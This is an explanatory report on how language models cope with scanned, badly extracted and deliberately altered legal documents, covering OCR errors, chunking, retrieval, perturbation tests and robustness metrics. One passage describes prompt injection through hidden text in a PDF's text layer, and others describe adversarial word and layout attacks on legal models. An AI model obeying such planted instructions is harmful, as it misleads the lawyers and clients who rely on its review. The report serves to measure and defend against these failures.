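# How Well Large Language Models Handle Noisy, Misformatted and Manipulated Legal and Regulatory Documents

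## How legal documents reach a language model and how robustness is tested

Large language models are programs, trained on very large amounts of text, that answer questions and follow instructions written in ordinary language. Law firms, companies, courts and regulators use them to review contracts, summarise filings, search statutes and sort evidence. These documents are often in poor condition. Many began as paper and were photocopied more than once, and others contain leftover formatting from several word processors. Occasionally, someone has deliberately altered a document.

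Robustness is the extent to which a model's answers stay correct when its input changes in ways that should not affect them. In their survey *Robustness in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Mishra (2025) use a wider definition that includes safety and fairness, and they complain that researchers have no standard definition or common set of measures. The narrower definition is more useful to a lawyer who wants to know whether a smudged page changed the model's advice.

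### From a scanned lease to an answer

A tenant's lawyer might have a 2009 commercial lease and its 2015 and 2021 amendments in one PDF from an office scanner, and ask a model whether the tenant can leave early and on how much notice. In this example, clause 14.2 lets the tenant terminate on six months' notice, "subject to clause 22", which bars a tenant who owes rent from doing so. The 2021 amendment replaces "six" with "nine". The right answer is nine months, provided the tenant owes no rent, and it depends on passages from three places in the file.

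The scanner produces a picture of each page. Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts the picture into machine-readable characters, which the PDF stores as a text layer that a person reading on screen does not see. The text layer can differ from the picture. If the software misreads "nine" in the amendment as "none", the page still shows "nine", but the model receives "none".

Many extraction programs copy whatever text layer they find without looking at the page itself. Old scans often have a text layer from earlier OCR that still contains errors. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) found that simple copying got 91.4% of characters right in one group of such scans. If a scan has no text layer, these programs have nothing to copy. The pipeline in *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026), built for clinical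 trial protocols, therefore starts by checking whether there is a usable text layer. If there is, a program parses it, but if the layer exists and is unusable, the model has to read every character from an image of the page.

Correct characters can still arrive in the wrong order, because a PDF records where text sits on the page but often little about which pieces belong together. *Document Retrieval-Aware Chunking (D-RAC)* (2026) lists the usual problems: columns that run into each other, headers and footers in the middle of sentences, tables broken into fragments, and headings that software can only guess at from font size. In the lease, a footnote to the rent schedule may land inside the next clause without its number. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that a converter dropped words from a set of multi-column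 books, including some from headings, and that someone had to put the blocks of text back in order by hand.

Tables are the hardest content to extract. The extraction tool in the clinical trial pipeline finds tables by their ruled lines, so it would find no table in a rent schedule laid out only with spaces. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports that conventional OCR reordered the text of multi-column tables and garbled tables of contents in a Turkish legal and academic archive. The team switched to DotsOCR, a newer model that reads the page as an image. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026) used the same model on technical reports and found that it lost the cell structure in documents made up entirely of tables.

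Digits need a separate check because the surrounding sentence doesn't reveal when one is wrong. The medical-guideline pipeline in *Automatic Generation of Executable BPMN Models from Medical Guidelines* (2026) checks that extraction preserves numerical thresholds, and sends any value outside a plausible range to a person. The range check would catch a notice period of 900 months but miss 56 days in place of 65.

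Next a program splits the text into passages, known as chunks, so that a search step can find the relevant ones. Ordinary splitters cut at a set length. *StrucChunk* (Singh, Tripathi and Singh, 2026) measured how this affects statutes. On India's Code of Criminal Procedure, only 7.7% of an ordinary splitter's boundaries matched real section boundaries, against 100% for a splitter that follows the document's own structure. In a collection of Thai financial laws, 29.6% of sections were too long to fit in one fixed-size chunk. The structure-aware method also kept 97.6% of documented cross-references together with the text they point to, while the ordinary method kept none. This is partly because ordinary splitters aren't designed to include the other provision, but the lease's words "subject to clause 22" would still reach the model without clause 22.

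The search step, retrieval, compares the question with every chunk, either by shared words or by a numerical representation of meaning, and gives the model the few that match best. Better splitting improves retrieval. For 501 queries on the Indian code, the share with the right section among the top five results rose from 55.7% to 80.4%, and Singh and colleagues attribute 88% of the gain to the splitting. They did not test whether the final answers improved.

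Retrieval can also return passages from the wrong document. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) notes that contracts tend to start from a template and then depart from it in negotiated details. A landlord's archive may therefore hold hundreds of leases that differ in a name, a date and a notice period. In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) ran a standard retrieval system over 362 non-disclosure agreements, and more than 95% of the passages it returned came from the wrong agreement. Their legal experts suspect that the boilerplate is the cause. Adding a model-written summary of about 150 characters to the start of every chunk reduced the error substantially. Even within the right file, retrieval may miss an amendment that reads "in clause 14.2, for 'six' substitute 'nine'", because it shares almost no words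 with a question about leaving a lease early.

A lawyer can skip splitting and retrieval by giving the model the whole file, but this does not undo the losses from OCR and extraction. A lease of ordinary length fits easily in current models' context windows.

If the 2021 amendment was lost before the text reached the model, the model will probably answer six months and quote clause 14.2 accurately, and nothing in the answer will look wrong. One safeguard is to record what the model received. The pipeline in *Traceable by Design* (2026), which processes responses to European Union consultations, stores a file for each document that lists every paragraph and marks whether the model was given it.

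A text layer can also pass words to the model that readers don't see, in white type on a white page, in microscopic type or behind an image. Placing such text so that a model will treat it as an instruction instead of as material to analyse is called prompt injection. Filings in Brazil and Connecticut have contained it.

*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested models on school mathematics problems with invisible Unicode control characters inserted after every character. Models read text in tokens, usually whole words or large parts of words, and the insertions break each word into single letters with junk between them. One insertion per character cut Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 95.6% to 57.5%, and three cut it to 2.2%. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell much less, from 94.4% to 88.5% with one insertion and 70.6% with three. These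 were 2025 models, and the amount of inserted text was extreme. Instructing Qwen3-30B to remove the noise first raised its accuracy to 72.8% with one insertion per character, and a simple filter that deletes such characters before the text reaches the model should work better still.

### Accident, formatting and intent

Documents in this pipeline can have three kinds of problems. Accidental noise includes typing errors, OCR mistakes and words lost in extraction. Inconsistent formatting changes how the content is presented but not the content itself. For example, one party may write "14.2" and the other "14(b)", or one amendment may be dated "3 April" and the next "04/03". Deliberate manipulation is a change someone makes to alter the model's answer.

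Surveys of the field mainly distinguish accidental errors from deliberate attacks. Kumar and Mishra treat resilience to attacks separately from the handling of typos and OCR mistakes, although they point out that an attacker can use typos too. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, define robustness with a formula in which the model faces the worst perturbation from an allowed set. That standard is too severe for scanner noise, because scanning errors are not chosen to defeat the model, and a firm can estimate roughly what to expect from average accuracy over many noisy pages. But an opponent who can test edits on the same model in advance will keep one that works, so average accuracy over random edits is a poor guide to performance under attack.

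Law is more exposed to manipulated documents than most fields because the people who supply the documents often gain if they are misread. In litigation, much of the evidence comes from the other side. In a negotiation, the counterparty sends the draft, and in a compliance review, the company under review supplies the files.

Legal drafting also has little redundancy, so a contract often lacks the context that usually lets a reader or a model correct a misprint in a newspaper. "The landlord shall repair the roof" creates a duty, but changing "shall" to "may" makes the repair optional. Both versions are grammatical, and nothing nearby reveals the change. The same is true of a wrong digit in a notice period or a cross-reference to clause 22 that should read clause 23.

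### A perturbation test, step by step

A perturbation is a controlled change to a test input. The standard way to measure robustness is to run a model on the same items with and without a perturbation.

The tester first needs a dataset with known answers, such as 200 lease clauses with a lawyer's judgment of whether each one lets the tenant terminate.

The prompt, meaning the instructions that accompany each clause, has to stay fixed because its wording alone can change answers. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) urges caution about legal interpretation by models for this reason, but cites a study that found GPT-5 relatively stable across prompt wordings when it reasons before answering. Smaller models are less stable. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) put 30 questions about contracts to Qwen-3.5-9B three times under each of four request configurations. The contracts, questions and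 scoring rules stayed the same, but moving from one configuration to the next changed 6, 24 and 21 of 90 paired answers.

The next step is to alter the text. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) uses a typical design, introducing typing errors, doubled letters or missing letters into 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in a question, which makes nine altered versions of each dataset. Testing several error rates is better than testing one because it shows whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly.

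The tester then has to check whether the change altered the right answer. A different answer from the model counts as a failure only if the change was label-preserving, meaning that it left the legally correct answer the same. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a large study led from Meta, used an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' material, to check 2,400 questions with typos, deleted words, or merged and split words. The judge found five in which the change had damaged something essential. The damage involved small logical words, such as a broken "greater than". Three human annotators labelled a smaller sample, and the judge agreed with them 94% of the time.

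For word-level edits, Tran (2026) reports a much lower figure in *perturber*, a catalogue of perturbations from IBM. A judge model found the meaning unchanged in 74% of pairs, though the test corpus had only six inputs. Tran's judge assessed whether the two texts meant the same, while Brittlebench's assessed whether the same answer still held. Brittlebench's criterion is the right one for legal work, but a lawyer should apply it. For example, Tran's catalogue includes an edit that turns numbered lists into dashes. This is harmless in a quiz question, but in the lease it deletes the number 22, so clause 14.2 refers to a number that no longer exists.

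Early legal studies were sometimes loose about preserving a document's meaning when altering its text. In *Adversarially Robust Neural Legal Judgement Systems* (2023), Raj and Devi attacked court-outcome classifiers by replacing the words that mattered most to a prediction with near-synonyms. The accuracy of BERT, an older language model, fell from 81.21% to 33.12% on European human rights cases. One of their two printed examples has the word "No" added to a sentence about the accused, so part of that fall may come from cases whose meaning had changed.

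Some tests use label-changing edits, which alter a legally material point so that the correct answer changes. For instance, the tester might replace "shall" with "may" and record the new correct answer. A model that repeats its old answer fails. Researchers have run such tests on Chinese criminal cases.

Finally the tester runs both versions and compares them item by item.

### What to count

Suppose the model gets 160 of the 200 clauses right in their clean form and 150 right after the perturbation, with 18 answers changing from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right.

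| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 142 | 18 | 160 |
| Wrong before | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

All the common measures come out of this table.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | right before ÷ all items | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% |
| Perturbed accuracy | right after ÷ all items | 150 ÷ 200 = 75% |
| Performance drop ratio | (clean accuracy − perturbed accuracy) ÷ clean accuracy | (80 − 75) ÷ 80 = 6.25% |
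| Surviving correct answers | right both times ÷ right before | 142 ÷ 160 = 88.75% |
| Invariance | same answer both times ÷ all items | (142 + 32) ÷ 200 = 87% |
| Attack success rate | attacks with the intended effect ÷ attacks tried | 18 ÷ 160 = 11.25% |

Accuracy fell by only 5 points, yet 26 answers changed. Eighteen correct answers became wrong and eight wrong ones happened to become correct, so the fall in accuracy understates how many correct answers were lost. Tran reports a more extreme case with general science questions, where swapping commonly confused words, such as "their" and "there", barely changed accuracy on any model but changed about fifty answers on each.

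The attack success rate in the table measures how often an attack turns a right answer wrong, so it counts only the 160 clauses the model got right before the attack. Dividing by all 200 clauses would give 9% for the same events. Other studies count an attack as successful when the model obeys a hidden instruction, regardless of the effect on accuracy, so rates are comparable only where the definitions match.

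Because the questions here are yes or no, the 32 clauses that were wrong twice must have received the same wrong answer twice. With more options, some of those answers could differ, and invariance could be as low as 71%. Invariance measures only whether answers stay the same. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, 2025) points out that a closely related measure, sensitivity, needs no correct answers. The same is true of invariance, so a firm could compute it on its own unlabelled contracts. But invariance does not show whether the model's answers are right. Qwen-3.5-9B gave the same answer in all twelve observations to 20 of its 30 contract questions, and four of those 20 answers were wrong.

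### Models that disagree with themselves

A changed answer can be attributed to a perturbation only if the model would have given the same answer again on the original text, and often it would not. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tests three models on write-ups of 500 disputes from US appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented, asking which side should win. Each model received each question 20 times in identical wording, with temperature, the setting for randomness, at zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. The questions were deliberately hard, and a legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis in them; the models had weighed the same arguments differently.

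Those were models of 2024, since replaced. The newer evidence covers other tasks and points the same way:

- In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model extracted the legal issues from 50 judgments twice under identical settings. The two runs agreed at 78.3% on F1, a score that falls when either run lists issues the other lacks. Agreement between the model and human experts ranged from 72.7% to 83.6%, so the model differed from itself about as much as it differed from a person.
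- *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) sent 70 prompts built from US regulatory files to 14 commercial model services, five times on each of two days. The number of prompts whose assessments did not reproduce ran from 0 to 18 of 70, depending on the service. The highest count belonged to gpt-6-luna on Microsoft's Azure. With a set of 49 shorter prompts, nine of the 14 services changed at least some of their wording on nearly every one.

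Total scores vary much less from run to run than single answers do. In ten runs of the small model Llama 3 8B on legal argument classification, *LAMUS* (2026) recorded accuracies between 73.72% and 75.58%. A 1-point fall would not stand out because it is smaller than that spread, but a 5-point fall would.

A sound test therefore runs the unaltered items several times first. Suppose a second clean run of the lease example changed nine answers from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right. About half of the 18 losses and all eight gains would then be ordinary variation between runs. The counts also need to be checked against chance. If changes were equally likely in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about once in thirteen tests, which is too often to rule out chance with much confidence. Two hundred clauses is a small sample for detecting an effect of this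 size.

### Why two studies of "typos" may not agree

Even careful results are hard to compare because each research team tends to write its own perturbations, and different ones could all appear in a results table as "typos". By default, Brittlebench gives every word a 50% chance of a typing error. LANTERN puts errors in 10%, 30% and 50% of words and treats doubled and missing letters as separate tests. Tran's catalogue has one entry for typos in general and another that imitates real keyboard slips.

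Tran built the catalogue to fix this. It defines 68 perturbations in 11 families, from word-level errors and look-alike characters to line breaks, date formats and paraphrases. The software applies one perturbation at a time, and the same input and settings always give the same output, except for rewrites that need a language model. There is no sign yet that legal studies have adopted this proposed standard, and a lawyer would still have to vet each edit for use on contracts.

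The choice of perturbation matters because models are sensitive to different ones. Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six models whose weights anyone can download on general knowledge, science and reasoning questions. Under the most harmful word-level edit, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell by an average of 6.5 points across six benchmarks, and GPT-5's, with reasoning set to a minimum, fell by 9.3. Padding, which adds stray spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at either end of the text, lowered Claude's score by only 1.9 points but Llama 3.1 8B's by 21.6.

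Perturbations lower some models' scores more than others', which can change their ranking. A single perturbation changed the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Tran overstates this result by describing it as a reversal between two models in 63% of cases. The figure counts any change in the order of the six, which could be a single swap between two nearly tied models. Brittlebench also ran each test only once and acknowledges that it cannot separate the effect of a perturbation from run-to-run noise. Some of the changes were still substantial. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, padding with quotation marks or line breaks lowered agreement between rankings to between 0.63 and 0.67, while splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation left it near 0.9. A firm that chooses between two models by their scores on clean text may therefore pick the one that does worse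 on its own scans.

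## Scanned pages and lost layout

Few contracts are free of extraction damage. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) reports stray spaces inside words, such as "Govern ment" and "righ ts", in 90% of 120 contracts sampled from a working review system. The same fault appeared in all 120 contracts sampled from the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD), a public collection of 510 contracts that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Legal researchers often use CUAD as clean text, so some published accuracy figures for clean text were measured on slightly damaged text.

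A split word is easy to understand, but worse scans lose whole characters. Converting a page to text can also remove the layout that shows where a clause begins or which words someone has crossed out.

### Damaged images

Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, tested how models perform when the page image itself deteriorates. Their benchmark, OCR-Robust, published in June 2026, has 812 images, each with a question that requires reading text and reasoning about it, such as working out the percentage increase between two years on a chart. One part has 482 images of documents, receipts, signs, handwritten notes, screenshots and mathematics problems. The other has 330 images of charts, tables and geometry diagrams. The benchmark has no category for legal documents.

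The team damaged every image in five ways. Glass blur scatters neighbouring pixels, motion blur smears them in one direction, elastic deformation bends the page, colour shift moves the red, green and blue layers out of alignment, and snow adds white flecks over the text. The team applied each at three severities, giving 15 damaged versions of every image. They chose these five from 18 candidates after a pilot with six models, partly because these separated robust models from fragile ones. The five types are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how a model will handle pages from an office scanner.

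Sixteen of the 18 systems were vision-language models, which take the image directly. The other two ran OCR first and gave a language model only the text.

The main measure is retention, which is accuracy on damaged images divided by accuracy on clean ones. It equals one minus the performance drop ratio. Average retention is the mean of this ratio over all 15 conditions. Any value above 1 counts as 1, so a gain under one kind of damage cannot offset a loss under another. Worst-case retention is the ratio for the condition with the lowest accuracy. A combined index, the cube root of clean accuracy × average retention × worst-case retention, penalises a model that does badly on any of the three.

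| System | Documents and other text: clean accuracy | Average retention | Worst case | Charts, tables, diagrams: clean accuracy | Average retention | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7% | 0.986 | 0.920 | 71.5% | 0.980 | 0.860 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking mode | 79.1% | 0.998 | 0.932 | 69.7% | 0.977 | 0.870 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7% | 0.911 | 0.799 | 71.8% | 0.876 | 0.717 |
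| GPT-5.1 | 60.6% | 0.986 | 0.882 | 49.7% | 0.931 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 79.7% | 0.961 | 0.875 | 78.2% | 0.892 | 0.624 |
| OCR, then GPT-5.1 | 52.9% | 0.902 | 0.753 | 26.4% | 0.982 | 0.805 |
| OCR, then Gemini 3 Flash, thinking mode | 65.2% | 0.938 | 0.796 | 48.8% | 0.910 | 0.665 |

A model's average accuracy on damaged images can be much higher than its accuracy under the worst condition. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an open-weight model, had the highest accuracy on clean charts, tables and diagrams, at 78.2%. It kept 89% of that on average when the images were damaged, for an accuracy of about 70%, but fell to about 49% under its worst condition (78.2 × 0.624). Gemini 3 Flash was almost seven points less accurate on clean images but never fell below about 61%. GPT-5.2 had nearly the same clean accuracy as Gemini 3 Flash but fell to about 51%.

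Part of the gap between average and worst case is due to chance, because the lowest of 15 scores is always below their mean. Cheng and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling the questions. For worst-case retention on charts, tables and diagrams, the 95% interval was 0.793 to 0.914 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.645 to 0.792 for GPT-5.2, so the difference between the two models is probably real.

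Across all systems, worst-case retention averaged 0.826 on documents and other text but only 0.676 on charts, tables and diagrams. A blurred word is usually still readable, but a chart value may depend on exactly where a bar ends. In a legal file, rent schedules, fee tables and financial annexes would be the pages most at risk. The gap may be smaller on black-and-white scans, because colour shift was one of its main causes and these scans have no colour layers to move out of alignment. At the highest severity of colour shift, several models lost over 40% of their clean accuracy.

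Real scans usually have several faults at once. In a small trial with GPT-5.1, pixelation and snow together cut accuracy on documents and other text from 61.6% to 49.0%, a drop nearly twice the sum of the losses each caused alone. For most other pairs of faults, the combined loss was closer to the sum of the separate losses.

Retention can also mislead because it is the ratio of degraded to clean accuracy, so it can fall even when both rise. When the team told Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step, its accuracy on clean charts, tables and diagrams rose from 49.4% to 76.1%, and its accuracy in the worst condition rose from about 31% to about 45%, but its worst-case retention fell from 0.632 to 0.594.

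### Reading the image or running OCR first

In OCR-Robust, models that read the image did better than pipelines that first extracted the text with OCR. GPT-5.1 answered 60.6% of the questions on clean documents when given the images and 52.9% when given text extracted by PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, a small model built for OCR. On charts, tables and diagrams, the figures were 49.7% and 26.4%. But Cheng and colleagues tried only one OCR program, and text extracted from a geometry diagram doesn't include the drawing.

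Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026), in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, found the reverse on business documents. Their benchmark has 570 documents from 12 industries, most of them chosen for difficult features such as multiple columns, watermarks and tables that run over a page break. GPT-5 answered 73.5% of questions correctly from OCR text and 52.9% from images of the retrieved pages. Extracted text may work better for dense pages and images for charts, but neither experiment tested that directly.

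Many image-reading models also correct scrambled words they are meant to copy, returning "problem" for "prbolem", a mistake that older OCR programs do not make. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 systems on 1,455 perfectly legible printed pages in English, Chinese and Korean, with about 5% of the characters changed. On the English pages, olmOCR-2-7B, a model built for transcription, restored 58.6% of scrambled words to their normal spelling, and Qwen3.5-4B restored 27.4%. The traditional OCR programs and Gemini 3 Flash restored none, so a model can read from images without making this mistake.

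Lee and colleagues list legal documents among those that need literal transcription. If a deed spells a buyer's name "Jonhson", the misspelling is part of the record, and a lawyer checking title needs to see it. Altering some words on a page raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the other words to 7.3 times its level on unaltered pages.

Guessing is a greater danger when the page is hard to read. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) reports that models rely too heavily on their expectations about language when a document is blurred, partly covered or low in contrast. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, describes the same risk for badly degraded archives. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five open-weight vision-language models with two traditional OCR systems on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. After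 the researchers altered some characters, all five models strayed further from the printed text than either OCR system did.

Traditional OCR often turns a misread word into a non-word, which a reader or a spell-checker will notice. A language model may instead guess a plausible word, and nothing in the text then shows the error. A firm could run both on the same page and have a person check every sum, date and name on which they differ.

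### Why wrong digits survive

Researchers usually report OCR quality as a character error rate. This is the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the text, divided by the length of the correct text.

The sum $1,250,000 has ten characters. If each character has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the probability that the whole sum is correct is 0.99^10, or about 90%. A contract with 40 such sums would have about four wrong, and the chance that all 40 are right is 0.99^400, or under 2%.

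| Character error rate | Chance that a ten-character sum survives | Expected wrong sums out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 0.4 |
| 1% | 90.4% | 3.8 |
| 5% | 59.9% | 16 |
| 10% | 34.9% | 26 |

Real errors cluster on faded pages and along creases rather than occurring independently, so the same error rate damages fewer sums but damages each one more. Some errors, such as a lost comma, are harmless. If only errors in each sum's seven digits count, a 1% rate gives 2.7 wrong sums instead of 3.8.

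A model can repair "terminati0n" because only one English word fits, and the rest of the clause confirms it. It can't repair a misread digit this way, as with the notice period in the lease, because the wrong number can be just as plausible. For example, $1,260,000 is as believable a price as $1,250,000. The model can recover the right figure only if the document repeats the information, for instance by also writing the sum in words or by giving a total that the items must add up to.

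Average accuracy hides errors in sums of money because the sums make up so few of a contract's characters. A contract of 100,000 characters with a 1% error rate has about 1,000 wrong characters, of which about four fall in its 40 sums. A model that corrected every error outside the sums would fix 99.6% of the total but still report about four wrong amounts, which would barely lower its score on a test mainly about wording.

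*MultiOCR-QA* (Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025) measured how much noisy OCR text affects answers. The study asked six open-weight models the same questions with the raw OCR text of old books and newspapers and with a corrected version. The raw text had an average character error rate of 9.9% in English and 5.2% in French. The models, which included Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2.5 72B, date from 2024 or earlier.

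The loss was larger when the team scored the answers more strictly. In English, a score for similarity of meaning fell by 2% to 5%, depending on the model. The share of responses that contained the correct answer word for word fell by 8% to 15%, and the share that matched it exactly by 16% to 24%. In French, similarity of meaning fell by less than 2%, but the share containing the correct answer fell by about 20%. The German figures are much worse, but we can conclude little from them because native speakers rated the German reference answers only 1.59 out of 5 for correctness.

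Strict scoring is sometimes too harsh. One model copied "Bürgermeistet" from a page where the word should have been "Bürgermeister" (mayor), but any German reader would understand it. For a sum or a date, only the strict score is useful, because a score based on similarity of meaning would rate a wrong answer of $1,260,000 as very close to the right one.

The team also had Gemma 2 27B correct the text before answering, on 513 English questions with a manually prepared reference text. Exact matches rose from 9.4% to 12.3%, compared with 16.8% using the reference text. But the share of responses containing the correct answer fell from 46.2% to 43.1%, which suggests that the clean-up also removed some correct answers. Piryani and colleagues say the clean-up improved all three measures, but their results contradict this. Correcting the answers afterwards, without the passage, gave worse results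 than making no corrections.

Stronger models lost less in a test on regulatory filings. *Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Writer, added simulated OCR errors to annual reports filed with the SEC, with the chance of error capped at 10% per character. An LLM judge decided whether each of 220 answers was relevant and free of invented content. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.95 with or without the errors, while its o1 fell from 0.97 to 0.94 and its o3-mini from 0.98 to 0.90. Annual reports often repeat their main figures, which probably helped the models. The test also left out the faded lines and broken tables of real scans.

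### Hardly anyone tests legal scans

Published tests on real legal scans are scarce, and the closest ones measure something else. *OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used 1,261 PDFs from seven fields, including law, with some contracts taken from CUAD. Over all seven fields combined, performance was at least 14% lower with the best OCR output than with correct text. The study used small and medium-sized models from 2024 to answer the questions.

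Property deeds have had more attention because of racial covenants, clauses that barred people from owning or occupying a home because of their race. *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (2025) describes a system that runs OCR on scanned deeds from Santa Clara County, California, and compares five ways of finding the covenants, including a specially trained language model. *Augmenting Human-Centered Racial Covenant Detection and Georeferencing with Plug-and-Play NLP Pipelines* (Pyo and Jiao, 2025) uses material from Mapping Prejudice, a project whose volunteers transcribe deeds by hand. That project has found volunteers technically superior to full automation. A search for covenants can succeed if one telling phrase is readable after scanning, so good results would not show that a model gets every sum and date right.

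No published test seems to measure how many of a model's answers change when it reads bad scans of leases or court records instead of clean copies of the same documents. A firm therefore has to test the model on its own bad scans, preferably as a separate sample.

### Layout that carries meaning

OCR can read every character correctly and still change a contract's meaning. Sun and colleagues describe a clause that set a 60-day delivery deadline and a penalty of $2,000 a day, with the earlier figures of 90 days and $5,000 struck out. The OCR program kept the struck-out text but dropped the lines through it. The model received "ninety (90) sixty (60) days" and "$5,000 $2,000 per day", failed to identify the terms in force, and attributed the conflicting figures to drafting errors.

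Sun and colleagues found the same pattern across their benchmark. On pages with watermarks, average OCR accuracy was 80.5% and the model answered 90.2% of questions correctly. On pages where underlining, colour or strikethrough carried meaning, OCR accuracy was slightly higher, at 82.9%, but the model answered only 52.8% of questions correctly. Part of that gap arises because the team wrote the questions for these pages by hand to ask about the formatted text. GPT-5 generally answered more accurately from OCR text than from page images, but these pages were the main exception, with accuracy rising from 40.3% with the text to 51.6% with the images. About half the answers were still wrong with the images, so a person should check any page with deletions or handwritten changes.

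The position of words matters too, especially to software that extracts fields from forms. Some of these programs receive each word with the coordinates of a box around it. *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen Tien and Le, 2025) tested the effect of shifting the boxes while keeping an overlap score of at least 0.6 with the originals, where 1 means an identical box. Shifts chosen to do the most harm cut the accuracy score of LayoutLMv3, a model that combines text, layout and image, by 13.3% on forms. When the attack also moved the pixels and altered the characters, the score fell by 29.2%.

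Language models that received only text and coordinates, including GPT-4.1 mini, lost much less under the layout attacks, at most 3.4 points on forms and 7.9 on receipts. The effect also depends on the task. When LayoutLMv3 answered questions about documents, randomly moving the boxes lowered its performance by 0.1%, while altering characters lowered it by 34.5%. Extracting fields depends more on position because the software has to pair a label such as "monthly rent" with the right figure. An opponent usually cannot change the coordinates that a firm's own OCR program produces, but whoever supplies a PDF controls the word positions in its text layer.

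### The same contract without its line breaks

In *The Hidden Structure* (May 2025), Braun, Lilienbeck and Mentjukov of the law firm Osborne Clarke tested how much a model's accuracy on contracts depends on visible formatting. In each run, the model answered 928 questions about CUAD contracts, covering exclusivity, non-compete clauses, exceptions to competitive restrictions, and promises not to solicit customers. The model had to answer yes or no and, if yes, quote the clause word for word. An answer counted as correct only if both parts were right.

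GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 received each contract in five versions: the original text, the same text with its extra line breaks removed, the output of Microsoft's Azure OCR on an image of the contract, and two transcriptions by GPT-4o from such images. One transcription was in plain text and the other was in Markdown, which marks headings and lists with symbols.

The team also compared two prompts. In the basic prompt, they put the whole task in the user's message. In the revised prompt, they moved the task into the system message, which holds a model's standing instructions, and told the model that it would receive structured text.

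| Version of the contract | GPT-4o, basic prompt | GPT-4o, revised prompt | GPT-4.1, basic prompt | GPT-4.1, revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 48.6% | 50.1% | 67.8% | 77.5% |
| Original, extra line breaks removed | 47.2% | not run | 48.1% | not run |
| Azure OCR | 47.3% | 51.1% | 49.0% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o transcription, plain text | 47.4% | not run | 67.0% | not run |
| GPT-4o transcription, Markdown | 47.6% | 52.3% | 66.9% | 80.0% |

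Removing the line breaks is the most direct test of formatting, because the words stay the same. It lowered GPT-4.1's score by almost 20 points. The model did about as badly on the Azure text, so most of the loss there probably came from flattened layout and little from misread characters.

The best result, 80.0%, is 31 points above GPT-4.1's score on the Azure text with the basic prompt. Better text accounts for 18 of those points if it is introduced before the revised prompt and 23 if it is introduced after, and the prompt accounts for the rest. The revised prompt both moved the instructions and told the model about the text's structure, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of those two changes. With that prompt, Markdown scored only 2.4 points higher than the original text, a difference small enough to be chance.

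It is not entirely clear from the scoring what the formatting improved. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o scored between 47% and 49% on every version, as did GPT-4.1 on the two flattened ones. A "no" answer needs no quotation, so models might score about this much if they got most of the "no" questions right but almost never reproduced a clause exactly. If that happened, line breaks helped GPT-4.1 quote clauses with the right beginning and end, but may have done little for its understanding of the contract. Braun and colleagues also had an LLM judge assess the content of some answers, but kept those results for a later report.

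OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, almost a year after GPT-4o, so the newer of the two models was the one that depended on layout. The paper mistakenly treats GPT-4.1 as the older model and concludes that newer models are less sensitive to formatting.

That sensitivity may not extend to other tasks. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications* (Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on IT support material. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 out of 100 for overall robustness, second to GPT-5.2 at 91.0. Across all the models, the average score was 85.5 for small edits to spacing, spelling, punctuation and wording, and 76.3 for moving parts of the prompt around. These texts were much simpler than contracts, so the line-break test still needs repeating on newer models. A firm can do this cheaply by stripping the line breaks from a few contracts with known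 answers and running its own model on both versions.

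## Random characters and substituted words in multilingual law exams

In *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025), Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues from Delft University of Technology and the University of Zurich altered letters and words in the material the model had to read, but kept the prompt fixed. This resembles ordinary legal work, where a firm reuses the same instructions on documents in very different condition.

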